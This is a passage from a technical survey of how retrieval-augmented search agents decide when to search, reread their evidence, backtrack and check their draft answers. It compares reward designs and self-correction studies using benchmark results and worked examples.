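The gate usually helped less than this. Averaged over three agents, the gain was 6.9 points on the code questions, 2.8 on MuSiQue and 1.1 on questions about long conversations. Some of the gain may come from the harness, which has the agent write its final answer from a short record of its findings. When Kausik and colleagues erased the agents' memory after every round, the gate lowered accuracy on MuSiQue by 2.9 points. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear how much the gate would help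 stronger models.

### Measuring over-search and under-search step by step

Controllers and gates correct an agent from outside. Training can change how the agent itself searches, but the training signal has to identify which searches were unnecessary and which were missing.

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues split each run into steps. For each step with a search, they asked the model to answer the subquestion from memory and the preceding context, and counted the step as over-search if it could. They counted a step without a search as under-search if what the model wrote was incorrect.

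On four multi-hop test sets, the search agent R1-Searcher had an over-search rate of 20.2% and an under-search rate of 63%. Search-R1's rates were 27.7% and 34%. The over-search rate is a share of the steps with a search, and the under-search rate is a share of the steps without one, so an agent that nearly always searches can have a high under-search rate based on only a few steps. Errors in steps without a search can also come from bad reasoning about good evidence, so the under-search rate probably overstates how often the agent failed to search when it needed to.

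Wu and colleagues then trained Search-R1 further with a method called β-GRPO, which rewards confident searching. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several runs on the same question. Their version takes the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its search queries, p_min, and sets

reward = 1 if the answer is right and p_min > β, and 0 otherwise.

A run with no searches only has to answer correctly. With β = 0.4, average exact match over seven test sets was 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for the same further training without the confidence condition. Under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but over-search fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%. The small effect on over-search makes sense, because a model can be confident about the wording of a query it doesn't need. The method also failed to teach the model to search effectively when training started from scratch, so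 the model has to know how to search beforehand.

### Why penalising search can backfire

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, reward each step directly. During training, the harness takes every search query and asks the model to answer it without searching. GPT-4.1 mini then compares this answer with the conclusion that the model reached after searching. If they match, the search was unnecessary. GPT-5 mini checks the steps without a search for errors. The reward for a whole run is

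R = A(1 − λ_f) + λ_f F + λ_p · A · F · (N_good / N).

A is 1 if the answer is right, F is 1 if the output has the required format, and N_good is how many of the N steps are neither over-search nor under-search. In the main experiments, λ_f is 0.2 and λ_p is 0.4. The reward for a right answer in the required format with three good steps out of four is 1 + 0.4 × ¾ = 1.3. The reward for a wrong answer in the required format is 0.2, no matter how few searches the model made. The model therefore can't increase its reward by skipping a search it needs to answer correctly.

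With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPRAG raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%, counting an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. Over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3% and under-search from 43.3% to 32.6%. The paper's abstract compares the 2.3% with a rate of over 27% from earlier work, but that work measured over-search differently, so the fall from 5.2% is the fairer comparison.

The best evidence that penalising search can cause under-search comes from versions of HiPRAG that score only one kind of step. These results are for a 3-billion-parameter model:

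| Training reward | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Also discourages over-search | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Also discourages under-search | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Also discourages both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only over-search made the model answer from memory more often when that answer was wrong, and the accuracy gain disappeared. Discouraging only under-search raised over-search by just half a point. For this model, skipping needed searches was clearly the bigger problem.

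### Adjusting the penalty as the model learns

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, show how over-search can develop during training. When they rewarded an agent only for its final answer, it was searching on nearly every question by step 50. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had retrieved enough evidence. Searching often helped it answer, and its reward, like Search-R1's, had no term for stopping.

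A fixed penalty for searching made the agent cut back on searches it needed. Its accuracy stayed below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. The need to search also changes as the model learns. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so labels made before training would have become outdated.

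SAAS tests this need during training. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled. The penalty for a run with N searches then depends on the results:

- If at least two attempts without search are right, the question doesn't need a search, and the penalty is αN.
- If no attempt without search is right but at least one with search is, the penalty is α · max(0, N − N_min). N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct run.
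- In all other cases, there is no penalty.

If the shortest correct run used two searches, a run with four loses 2α. Tang and colleagues apply this penalty only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving. With a 3-billion-parameter model, applying it from the start lowered final accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%.

N_min may still be too low for some questions. If one run guesses correctly after a single search, any correct run that searched more loses reward, even if its extra searches confirmed the answer.

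These are the average results over seven test sets, with another model judging the answers:

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

With the larger model, SAAS was about one point less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. Redundant searches made up 6.3% of the total for SAAS and 19.5% for HiPRAG. On questions that the model could answer from memory, SAAS searched 45.9% of the time and HiPRAG 100%. HiPRAG's own over-search rate is much lower, at 2.3%, because its test counts single queries and this one counts whole questions. Over-search rates from different papers are comparable only if they count the same thing.

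Tang and colleagues report two measures of over-search but no under-search rate, and some of their results suggest that SAAS searches too little on certain questions. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions, the 7-billion-parameter SAAS model made 0.74 searches per question and scored 47.8%, while HiPRAG made 1.96 and scored 56.0%. Fewer searches may not explain the whole gap, because Search-R1 made more searches than SAAS (1.24 per question) but scored lower (45.6%).

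Under the SAAS penalty, a correct answer from memory also scores higher than the same answer with a source. That is reasonable for trivia, but a fact-checking agent may need to search even when it already knows a claim is true, so that a reader can verify it.

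## Going back to evidence already found

An agent whose searches have stopped finding anything new may already have the fact it needs. It can then re-examine its evidence instead of running another query. This is likely to work better than a search in three situations:

- The agent misread a passage. Asked when a bridge opened, it reads "Work began in 1931, and the first cars crossed in 1935" and notes down 1931. Another search would probably return the same page and leave the wrong note in place.
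- A passage matters only in light of a later find. Asked where the architect of a library was born, the agent sees in round one that Anna Lind was born in Turku, and ignores it. In round four it learns that Lind designed the library.
- An early assumption was false. Asked about a mayor of Cambridge, the agent assumes the English city and spends five rounds on it before a page mentions Massachusetts. It then has to drop everything that depended on the assumption.

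Rereading can't help if no search has returned the fact, so the agent also has to recognise which problem it has.

### Misread passages

A misreading does lasting damage once the agent writes it down, because later steps build on the note. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, address this by storing the text an agent has read separately from its interpretation. Their method, EIR, works like this:

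1. The agent sees the titles of the 10 or 20 paragraphs supplied with a question and reads up to six of them, one at a time.
2. The harness copies every sentence the agent reads into a store. The model can cite these sentences but can't change them.
3. The agent keeps two lists, one of information it still needs and one of conclusions with the sentences that support them. The lists guide what it reads next.
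4. When the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns, the harness sets aside the answer and both lists. It calls the same model again with only the question and the stored sentences, and uses the answer from this final call.

The final call happens once per question, even if nothing looks wrong. A misreading can then affect the result only by leading the agent to the wrong paragraphs or making it stop too early.

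One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identify Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister. An agent using Reflexion, which retries with notes on earlier failures, read both facts in all five attempts but answered Eleanor each time. In a demonstration run, the EIR agent also settled on a wrong candidate while reading, but its final call returned the correct answer, Mary.

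Diehl and Lim tested EIR with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. These are the averages:

| Method | F1 | Model calls per question | Cost per question (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop of reading and answering | 47.9 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Checking every action before taking it | 47.5 | 35.3 | 2.68 |
| Reflexion, up to five attempts | 58.6 | 12.4 | 1.15–1.27 |
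| All supplied paragraphs in one call | 65.6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| EIR | 66.9 | 4.9 | 0.74 |

Reflexion scored lower than EIR, even though it had the unfair advantage of using the reference answer to decide when to stop. Giving the model all the paragraphs at once did almost as well as EIR at less than a quarter of the cost. This is only practical with a tiny collection, but the result suggests that much of EIR's lead over the ordinary loop comes from answering from the source text in a fresh call.

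The comparison with the ordinary loop also reflects differences in prompts and output formats. With Claude Haiku 4.5, up to 20% of the loop's answers were unreadable. A second experiment better isolates the effect of the final call. The agent searched 5.2 million Wikipedia introductions, and Diehl and Lim compared the answer it submitted with the answer from a final call that used the same evidence. F1 rose from 43.6 to 64.8 with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 55.0 to 61.9 with Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures cover only the runs in which the agent submitted a valid answer, which were 909 of 1,000 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 409 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the gain may come from better wording, since F1 penalises extra words. It is also unclear whether hiding the agent's conclusions from the final call matters or whether asking again is enough. Testing a final call that included the conclusions would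 help to settle this.

Even a fresh reading of the evidence often fails to produce the right answer. In the main experiment, 2,758 of EIR's 6,000 answers didn't exactly match the reference. For 1,510 of these (55%), the final call had every paragraph that the benchmark marks as necessary. Some of those answers were probably right but worded differently, so at most 55% of the errors came from misused evidence.

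In the other 1,248 cases, at least one necessary paragraph was missing, and rereading rarely helped. Repeating the final call on the same text produced 17 exact matches, while adding the missing paragraphs produced 335. The model was poor at telling whether it needed more text. When Diehl and Lim let it request up to two more paragraphs on any question, it did so for 49% of them. In about half of those cases, it already had all the necessary paragraphs.

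Correcting the agent's notes during the search didn't help much either. Diehl and Lim tried a version of EIR that linked each conclusion to the earlier ones it depended on and revised the linked conclusions when one changed. Its F1 was lower than standard EIR's in five of six comparisons, by up to 5.1 points.

### Passages that matter only later

EIR would handle the Anna Lind example well, because it would store the sentence about Turku whether or not the agent judged it useful. An agent that keeps only notes may have left the sentence out. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in agents that read a long set of documents piece by piece in a fixed order. Its baseline, MemAgent, rewrites a single memory after each piece, so it loses anything the new version omits.

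Their own agent, ReMemR1, keeps every earlier version of its memory. At each step, it writes a new memory and a callback query, which is a search over those earlier versions:

(mₜ₊₁, qₜ₊₁) = LLM(Q, cₜ, mₜ, R(qₜ)).

Q is the question, cₜ is the current piece of text and mₜ is the current memory. R(qₜ) is the earlier memory that contains the largest share of the words in the callback query qₜ. The model can therefore use an earlier memory when it writes the next one. It can't recover a fact it never wrote down, because ReMemR1 searches its memories and not the original text.

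One question asks which of two films, *Is There Justice?* and *The Barrier of Flames*, had the director who died first. The first piece of text gives 1944 as the year Stuart Paton died, but only the third identifies him as the director of *Is There Justice?* MemAgent had not recorded the date and answered wrongly. ReMemR1 recorded Paton's dates at the first step, kept them in its current memory throughout, and answered correctly. It didn't need to recall them, so this example doesn't show that the callback was responsible for the correct answer.

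The tests with a 3-billion-parameter model are more informative. These are the accuracy figures on HotpotQA, with random documents added to lengthen the text:

| Version | 50 documents | 400 documents | 6,400 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, no callback | 70.3% | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| MemAgent, always recalling with the user's question | 69.5% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| ReMemR1, rewarded only for final answers | 70.3% | 59.6% | 63.3% |
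| ReMemR1, also rewarded for useful memories and callbacks | 70.9% | 74.0% | 66.1% |

The second row shows that recalling old notes can hurt performance if the query is poor. The third row comes closest to testing the callback alone. That version scored 4.5 points higher than MemAgent with 6,400 documents but 9.2 points lower with 400. Each test used only about 128 questions, so 4.5 points is about six questions. The callback probably helps on very long texts, but the full system's advantage depends heavily on the extra rewards during training. Without any reinforcement learning, ReMemR1 scored 35.4% on 50 documents, compared with 60.2% for MemAgent, largely because the untrained model often got the required output format wrong.

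ReMemR1 can also bring back a misreading. In one run, the agent concluded from a list of cars in a racing series that Holden manufactures the Ford Falcon and the Toyota Supra. It later read the correct list of Holden models and added it to the memory, but it didn't remove the mistake and repeated it in its final answer. In the same run, it copied the callback query "who's the president of the United States?" from an example in its prompt.

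Another approach is to mark a doubtful passage when it first appears and judge it again later. Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, do this in a system for historians. TRACE for digital archives looks for relevant sources and doesn't write an answer. It splits a question into subquestions, and for each one the agent must alternate between searching and reviewing the results. It gives every passage one of three verdicts:

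- Accept, with a short reason that the system later uses to rank the document.
- Reject, which removes the passage from future results but leaves the rest of the document available.
- Hold, which puts the passage in a pool for later judgement.

At the end of each subquestion, the model receives the accepted passages, its notes, and summaries of the held passages. It can then accept any held passage that the other evidence now supports.

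Bian and colleagues tested the system on 1,752 questions about French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887. On average, its top ten results contained 85.6% of the needed documents, compared with 73.4% for a single search by embedding similarity. Holding and rejudging passages added only 0.5 points, while splitting the question into subquestions added 8.9. Holding and rejudging them helped slightly on most types of question but lowered the result from 69.5% to 67.4% on questions that compare sources.

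The gain was small even though the agent misjudged many needed documents. Of the needed documents missing from the top ten, the agent had found 36.8% and judged them irrelevant, about as many as it had never found (36.5%). It had held another 9.3% without ever accepting them. The final review covers only held passages, so the agent never rechecks passages it confidently but wrongly rejected. Reviewing a sample of rejected passages might recover more, but would require more model calls.

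In *MemRetriever*, Jiang, Li and Li (2026) let the agent decide when to review its evidence. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that collects evidence for another model, which writes the answer. In each round, the agent can run several searches at once, run one targeted search, or review its pool of evidence. In a review, it scores each passage, removes noise and duplicates, and ends the search if it judges the remaining evidence sufficient.

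A review that deletes the wrong passage can do more harm than no review. During training, the reward for each review is therefore

- −0.6 for each needed fact that the pool no longer covers, down to a minimum of −1.5; or
- if no needed fact was lost, 0.1 for each passage removed, up to a maximum of 0.3.

The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for removing two useless passages, but the reward falls to −0.6 if it also removes the only passage with a needed fact. An earlier reward, based on how closely the remaining passages resembled the reference evidence, taught the model to keep passages that looked relevant but lacked the key facts.

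On LOCOMO, a set of questions about long conversations, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0%, compared with 80.5% for a single search. The evidence passed to the answering model also shrank from 754 to 673 tokens. But the training changed how the agent searched and stopped as well as how it reviewed evidence, so it is unclear how much the reviews contributed.

### False assumptions

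When an early assumption proves false, correcting one note isn't enough, because the agent may have chosen several later searches on the basis of it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LOONGREFLECT*, let the agent return to the point before the mistake. The harness stores the run as a tree, and the model sees only the branch it is working on. Two special actions control the return:

- "Reflect" records what the evidence has established, what is missing or doubtful, and whether to continue or go back.
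- "Backtrack" describes the mistake and how to correct it. The harness then checks earlier points in the run, starting with the latest, and resumes from the first one that is free of the mistake.

The harness removes the abandoned branch from the visible context and adds a correction of one to three sentences. The branch stays in the full history, where it is useful for training.

In one run, the agent had to find out when the mother of Joanna of Aragon died. The first search identified her as Martha of Armagnac, the first wife of John I of Aragon. The agent then looked up John's second wife, Yolande of Bar, and found that she died in 1431. On reflection, it noticed that it had switched from looking for Joanna's mother to looking for a wife of Joanna's father. It went back to the first search result with a note that the person it needed was Martha, and found the right date, 23 October 1378.

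The researchers trained the model in two ways at once. A teacher that could see the whole tree and whether the run had succeeded, but not the answer, guided the wording of the reflections and backtracks. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. These are the average F1 scores over seven question sets with a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| AgenticRAG-R1, the strongest other system | 33.55 |
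| LoongReflect | 46.15 |
| LoongReflect without backtracking | 33.09 |
| LoongReflect without reflection | 30.84 |

The 13-point drop without backtracking is enough to account for the whole lead over AgenticRAG-R1, but it probably overstates how much backtracking helps. The largest drop, 20 points, came on TriviaQA, whose questions mostly depend on a single fact and so give the agent few long branches to abandon. If the researchers disabled backtracking only after training, part of the drop may also come from removing an action the model had learned to rely on. Counting how often a backtrack turned a failing run into a successful one would give a more direct measure.

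A more drastic option is to start again and keep only a record of the previous attempt. In *RE-TRAC*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, the agent completes a whole run, and a model then compresses it into a structured record of the evidence, uncertainties, failures and plans for further work. The next attempt starts from this record. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds, so the harness doesn't need a reference answer to decide when to stop.

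In the Cambridge example, the record might show that the mayor served in Massachusetts, that searches of English council records failed, and that the mayor's dates in office are still unknown. An independent second attempt could start from the same wrong assumption and repeat the same searches. *RE-TRAC* (2026) identifies such repetition as a common waste of budget in independent runs.

Zhu and colleagues report that Re-TRAC outperformed ReAct by 15–20% on BrowseComp with frontier models. It also used fewer tool calls and tokens in each successive round, which suggests that later attempts avoided repeating earlier work. Several attempts usually do better than one even if they share no information, so the fairest baseline is the same number of independent attempts with a way to choose among their answers. The record also contains the agent's conclusions, so a false conclusion could mislead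 the agent in every later attempt.

### What going back costs

Old evidence takes little space to store and little time to search. In ReMemR1's longest test, with 6,400 documents, searching the old memories took under two seconds and 0.34 megabytes. Writing a callback query at every step added more time, which helped to make ReMemR1's runs 15% to 48% longer than MemAgent's.

Showing the stored evidence to the model again can take much more computation. EIR's final call includes every sentence the agent has read, which is easy when the agent has read only a few short paragraphs. An agent that runs dozens of searches per question, as Tongyi-DR did in the stagnation experiments, might retrieve more text than fits in a single call.

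The number of extra calls depends mainly on how often the agent looks back at earlier evidence. EIR adds one call per question. In the first table, the method that checked every action needed 35 calls per question and did no better than the ordinary loop. TRACE for digital archives made about 34 calls per question, including its searches and reviews, at a total cost of about two cents.

Like another search, rereading can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. Diehl and Lim's results allow a rough comparison of the two:

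| Step | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final call, GPT-4.1 Mini | 254 of 909 | 33 | 24 points | 1 |
| Final call, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 of 409 | 20 | 9 points | 1 |
| Option to read more, both models | 211 of 6,000 | 83 | 2 points | 1.8 |

The first two rows come from the Wikipedia experiment. The last comes from the experiment with supplied paragraphs, where the option to read more came after the final call had corrected some mistakes. The table supports trying one fresh reading before searching again, at least when the evidence fits in a single call, but these differences mean it can't show that rereading is always more worthwhile than searching.

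Backtracking is riskier, because a wrong diagnosis can remove a correct branch from view. The agent then continues with a short, mistaken correction and can no longer see the evidence against it. The LoongReflect paper acknowledges that such errors can spread through the rest of a run, and it leaves for future work a measurement of how often the harness picks the right return point. A harness could reduce the risk by keeping exact copies of the passages from an abandoned branch, as EIR does, and discarding only the agent's conclusions about them.

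## Checking a draft answer before finishing

Before a run ends, the harness can prompt the agent to review its draft answer. Like rereading the evidence, this review can fix a wrong answer, but it can also make a correct one wrong.

### Errors corrected and answers spoiled

When a model reviews a draft answer, it either accepts the draft or reports an error and tries to repair it. The review corrects a wrong draft only if the model detects the error and repairs it. It can also make a correct draft wrong, if the model reports an error that isn't there and introduces one while trying to fix it.

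Suppose an agent writes 100 draft answers, and 60 are right. On review, it detects 60% of the wrong drafts and corrects half of those. It also wrongly flags 10% of the right drafts and makes a third of those wrong.

| | 60 right drafts | 40 wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as wrong | 6 | 24 |
| Result of the changes | 2 spoiled | 12 corrected |

The net effect is 12 − 2 = 10, so 70 answers are now right. In general,

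change in accuracy = (1 − p) · d · r − p · f · s,

where p is the share of drafts that are right, d the detection rate, r the repair rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of false alarms that spoil the answer.

The same review would give no net gain for an agent with 90 right drafts out of 100. It would correct 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 wrong answers and spoil 90 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 3 right ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect. The effect limits the value of another search in the same way.

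Reviewing repeatedly doesn't remove this limit. *MarkovScale* (2026) models repeated revision as a chain with two states, right and wrong, and fixed chances of moving between them. If each review corrects a wrong answer with probability b and makes a right one wrong with probability a, accuracy approaches b / (a + b). In the example, b is 0.3 and a is 1/30, so accuracy approaches 90% from any starting point, and an agent that started at 95% would get worse. Fixed chances are a simplification, since an error that survives one review is probably harder to catch than the average error.

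*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds a step, locating the error, between detecting it and repairing it. In its tests, a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors, compared with 82% for GPT-3.5, yet both corrected their errors more often than a stronger DeepSeek model did. This suggests that a model can sometimes fix an answer by reworking it, without first identifying the mistake.

### Early failures and newer results

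In 2023, models generally couldn't improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two reviews. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Model and test set | First answer | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
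| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The results in the last column required the answer key, which the harness used to stop as soon as an answer was right. The model therefore couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. Reflexion's experiment had the same advantage. The common-sense questions are multiple choice, so learning that an answer is wrong also leaves fewer options.

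Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 often changed right answers to wrong ones on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options looked plausible and that the request for a review biased the model towards choosing another option. Llama 2's accuracy on these questions fell from 64.0% to between 24.0% and 37.5% after one review, depending on the wording of the request.

They also questioned the comparisons behind some earlier successes. A review takes extra model calls, which an operator could instead use for independent attempts and a majority vote. With nine responses per question, debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% on school maths, while a majority vote scored 88.2%. On a writing task, reviewing seemed to help mainly because the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put those instructions into the first prompt,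 the first answers scored 81.8 and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1.

Newer models do better, especially when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without tools or outside feedback. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as shares of all questions, were:

| Task | Corrected | Spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
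| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 17.9% | 0.0% | +17.9 points |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 9.9% | 6.8% | +3.1 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75% | 13.25% | −0.5 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 8.5% | +2.5 |

In a SAT puzzle, the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. No model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers on this task. Within the hard-reasoning set, reviews also tended to help more on tasks that other models had rated as easy to verify.

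The expert questions show that a poor review can still produce a net gain. Only 11% of Claude Haiku 4.5's first answers were right, and its review changed 8.5% of all answers from right to wrong, so it abandoned about three quarters of its right answers. It may mostly have been swapping one guess for another, and the gain wasn't statistically significant.

Reviewing significantly improved the pooled results of the five models on every benchmark, so the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviewing with using the same number of extra calls for fresh attempts, so it is unclear whether reviewing was the best use of those calls.

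### Most rechecks only confirm

Many recent models check their work within a single response, without a separate review prompt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how much this helps. They collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight models and used another model to find every point where a response reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

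Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to correct.

Training on responses with more reflection made models more accurate, mainly by improving their first answers. Models trained on responses cut off at the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on responses cut off at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3.

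*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in checks of intermediate results, such as redoing a calculation. GPT-5 classified about 85% to 95% of these rechecks as only confirming the earlier result. The researchers then built a record of past rechecks and whether each had found an error. When a model began a recheck resembling ones that had rarely found an error, the harness prompted it to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

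A checker can be useful even if it confirms most results. If 95% of a model's intermediate results are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. Some confirmations are harmful because the model repeats a wrong answer and becomes no more likely to fix it, and Kang and colleagues count those as confirmatory too. To judge a checker, a researcher needs to know how many wrong answers it confirms.

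### Rereading and testing

A model that only rereads its draft gets no new information. If it misunderstood the problem when writing the draft, it may misunderstand it again when reviewing it. Running a program gives an external result that can contradict the draft even when the model has judged the draft correct. A search agent can get a similar check by looking for a source that would disprove its answer. EIR's final call is between rereading and an external check, since it adds no new evidence but bases the answer on text the model didn't write.

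*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of earlier work, concludes that self-correction works in tasks that provide reliable external feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared Reflexion with and without external tools. On HotpotQA, average accuracy across several models was 80.8% without any correction, 69.5% with Reflexion alone and 88.0% with Reflexion and tools. Another method, Self-Refine, also raised accuracy, to 85.5%, without tools. Each test set had only about 100 questions.

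Some search agents check their drafts against outside evidence. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) describes DeepVerifier, which lists likely errors in a draft and has another agent answer follow-up questions about them, using web search if necessary. A judge then scores the draft from 1 to 4. The original agent uses the feedback to try again until the answer is satisfactory or the agent reaches a retry limit.

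*AREX* (2026) checks a provisional answer against each condition in the question and directs the next round of research towards the unsupported ones. On the actor question from the start of the report, an agent using this check could accept that Kevin McCarthy appears in *An Annapolis Story* but treat the date of birth as unresolved. It would then search for the date instead of starting over.

### How ten agents checked their work

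An external signal helps only if the agent chooses a check that can expose the error and then acts on the result. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both steps in ten agents that carry out computing tasks by typing commands. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times.

For every run, the researchers used three language models to identify when the agent first had a complete solution. They replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and applied the official test, which the agent couldn't see, to find out whether the draft was right before the agent began checking it. They then looked at what the agent's first checks of that draft revealed and whether the final solution passed.

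The agents checked 99.53% of their complete drafts, even though their instructions didn't tell them to. On average, 31.93% of the drafts were right, and the checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong ones. Applied to 100 drafts, the average rates give roughly these numbers:

| | 32 right drafts | 68 wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks found no error | 29 | 26 |
| Checks exposed an error | 3 | 42 |
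| Agent repaired the error | – | 21 |

When a check reported an error, the draft was wrong 92.65% of the time, but only 51.52% of the drafts that passed were right.

The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors that their checks had correctly exposed. The researchers counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it, so the remaining errors may include some that agents never tried to repair, as well as failed repairs.

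In one successful run, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler checks every step. Its first complete proof failed to compile, and the error message showed the line and the two expressions that didn't match. The agent rewrote that part, and the new version compiled. A check that only confirmed the proof file existed would have passed the faulty version.

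Stronger models were better at repairing errors but often worse at finding them. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its errors, and it repaired 75.5% of those. Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 69.8% of its errors, but it repaired only 23.7% of those. Stronger models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors would be harder to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes a similar explanation for why stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors.

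Repair rates and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. A model that is good at the tasks will tend to score well on both, so the correlation doesn't establish that better repair causes most of the difference in accuracy. Still, average accuracy rose from 31.93% for the first complete drafts to 57.34% for the final solutions, so the agents' work after drafting helped a lot.

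### Learning to check its own drafts

Luo and colleagues propose a training method in which a smaller model, the student, writes a complete draft. A stronger model, the teacher, then takes over the same run, checks the draft, repairs any errors and checks again. The researchers keep only runs that pass the official test and train the student to imitate the teacher's part.

The obvious alternative is to train the student on whole runs by the teacher. However, the student would then learn to check the teacher's drafts, which may contain different mistakes from its own. Using the same tasks for both methods, the researchers got these success rates:

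| Student | Before training | Teacher's whole runs | Teacher checks student's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Part of the gain came from better first drafts. On average, the first complete drafts improved by 5.50 points, and the net gain after the draft grew by 7.24 points. The trained models turned correct drafts into wrong answers in under 2% of runs. These figures don't separate better detection of errors from better repair, so it is unclear whether the method fixed the main weakness, the large number of wrong drafts that pass the check.

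### Revising research reports

Revising a research report can add a missing fact but also remove a correct one. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 50 research tasks. A judge compared each report with criteria written by experts, such as facts to include and mistakes to avoid.

In one condition, the agents reviewed and revised their reports without outside feedback. In the other, a separate model used the judge's results to describe gaps in the research. It might advise an agent to consult primary sources, for instance, but it didn't supply the missing facts. These are the changes in the score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

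| Model | Own review | First revision with feedback | Second revision with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +2.42 | +15.35 | +1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.09 | +11.42 | −4.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.54 | +8.15 | +4.01 |

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reviewed its own reports, the revised versions met 199 criteria that the originals had missed, but failed 198 that the originals had met. The agents also searched more during these reviews than they had the first time, so access to new evidence wasn't enough. They needed feedback on which parts of their reports were weak, and without it they didn't direct the extra searches there.

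The feedback condition gave agents an advantage they would not have in ordinary use, because the feedback came from the same criteria that determined the score. The results show that agents can act on a good diagnosis of a draft's problems, but not where that diagnosis would come from in practice. A knowledgeable user might provide it, or a separate reviewer with its own sources.

Even good feedback helped less in the second revision, partly because the agents rewrote the whole report each time. GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited pages and no longer met 23.6% of the criteria it had previously met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its cited pages and no longer met 9.0% of those criteria. GPT-4.1's score on a financial report about CME Group fell from 14.0 to 10.1 in its first revision with feedback. The revision added several correct figures, but it also changed a correct net income to a wrong one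 and dropped a $500 million note from the list of debts.

This suggests that a harness should keep the old report and let the agent edit only the parts that need work. Sabharwal and colleagues recommend designs that preserve earlier content, but they didn't test any such design.

### How accurate a checker must be

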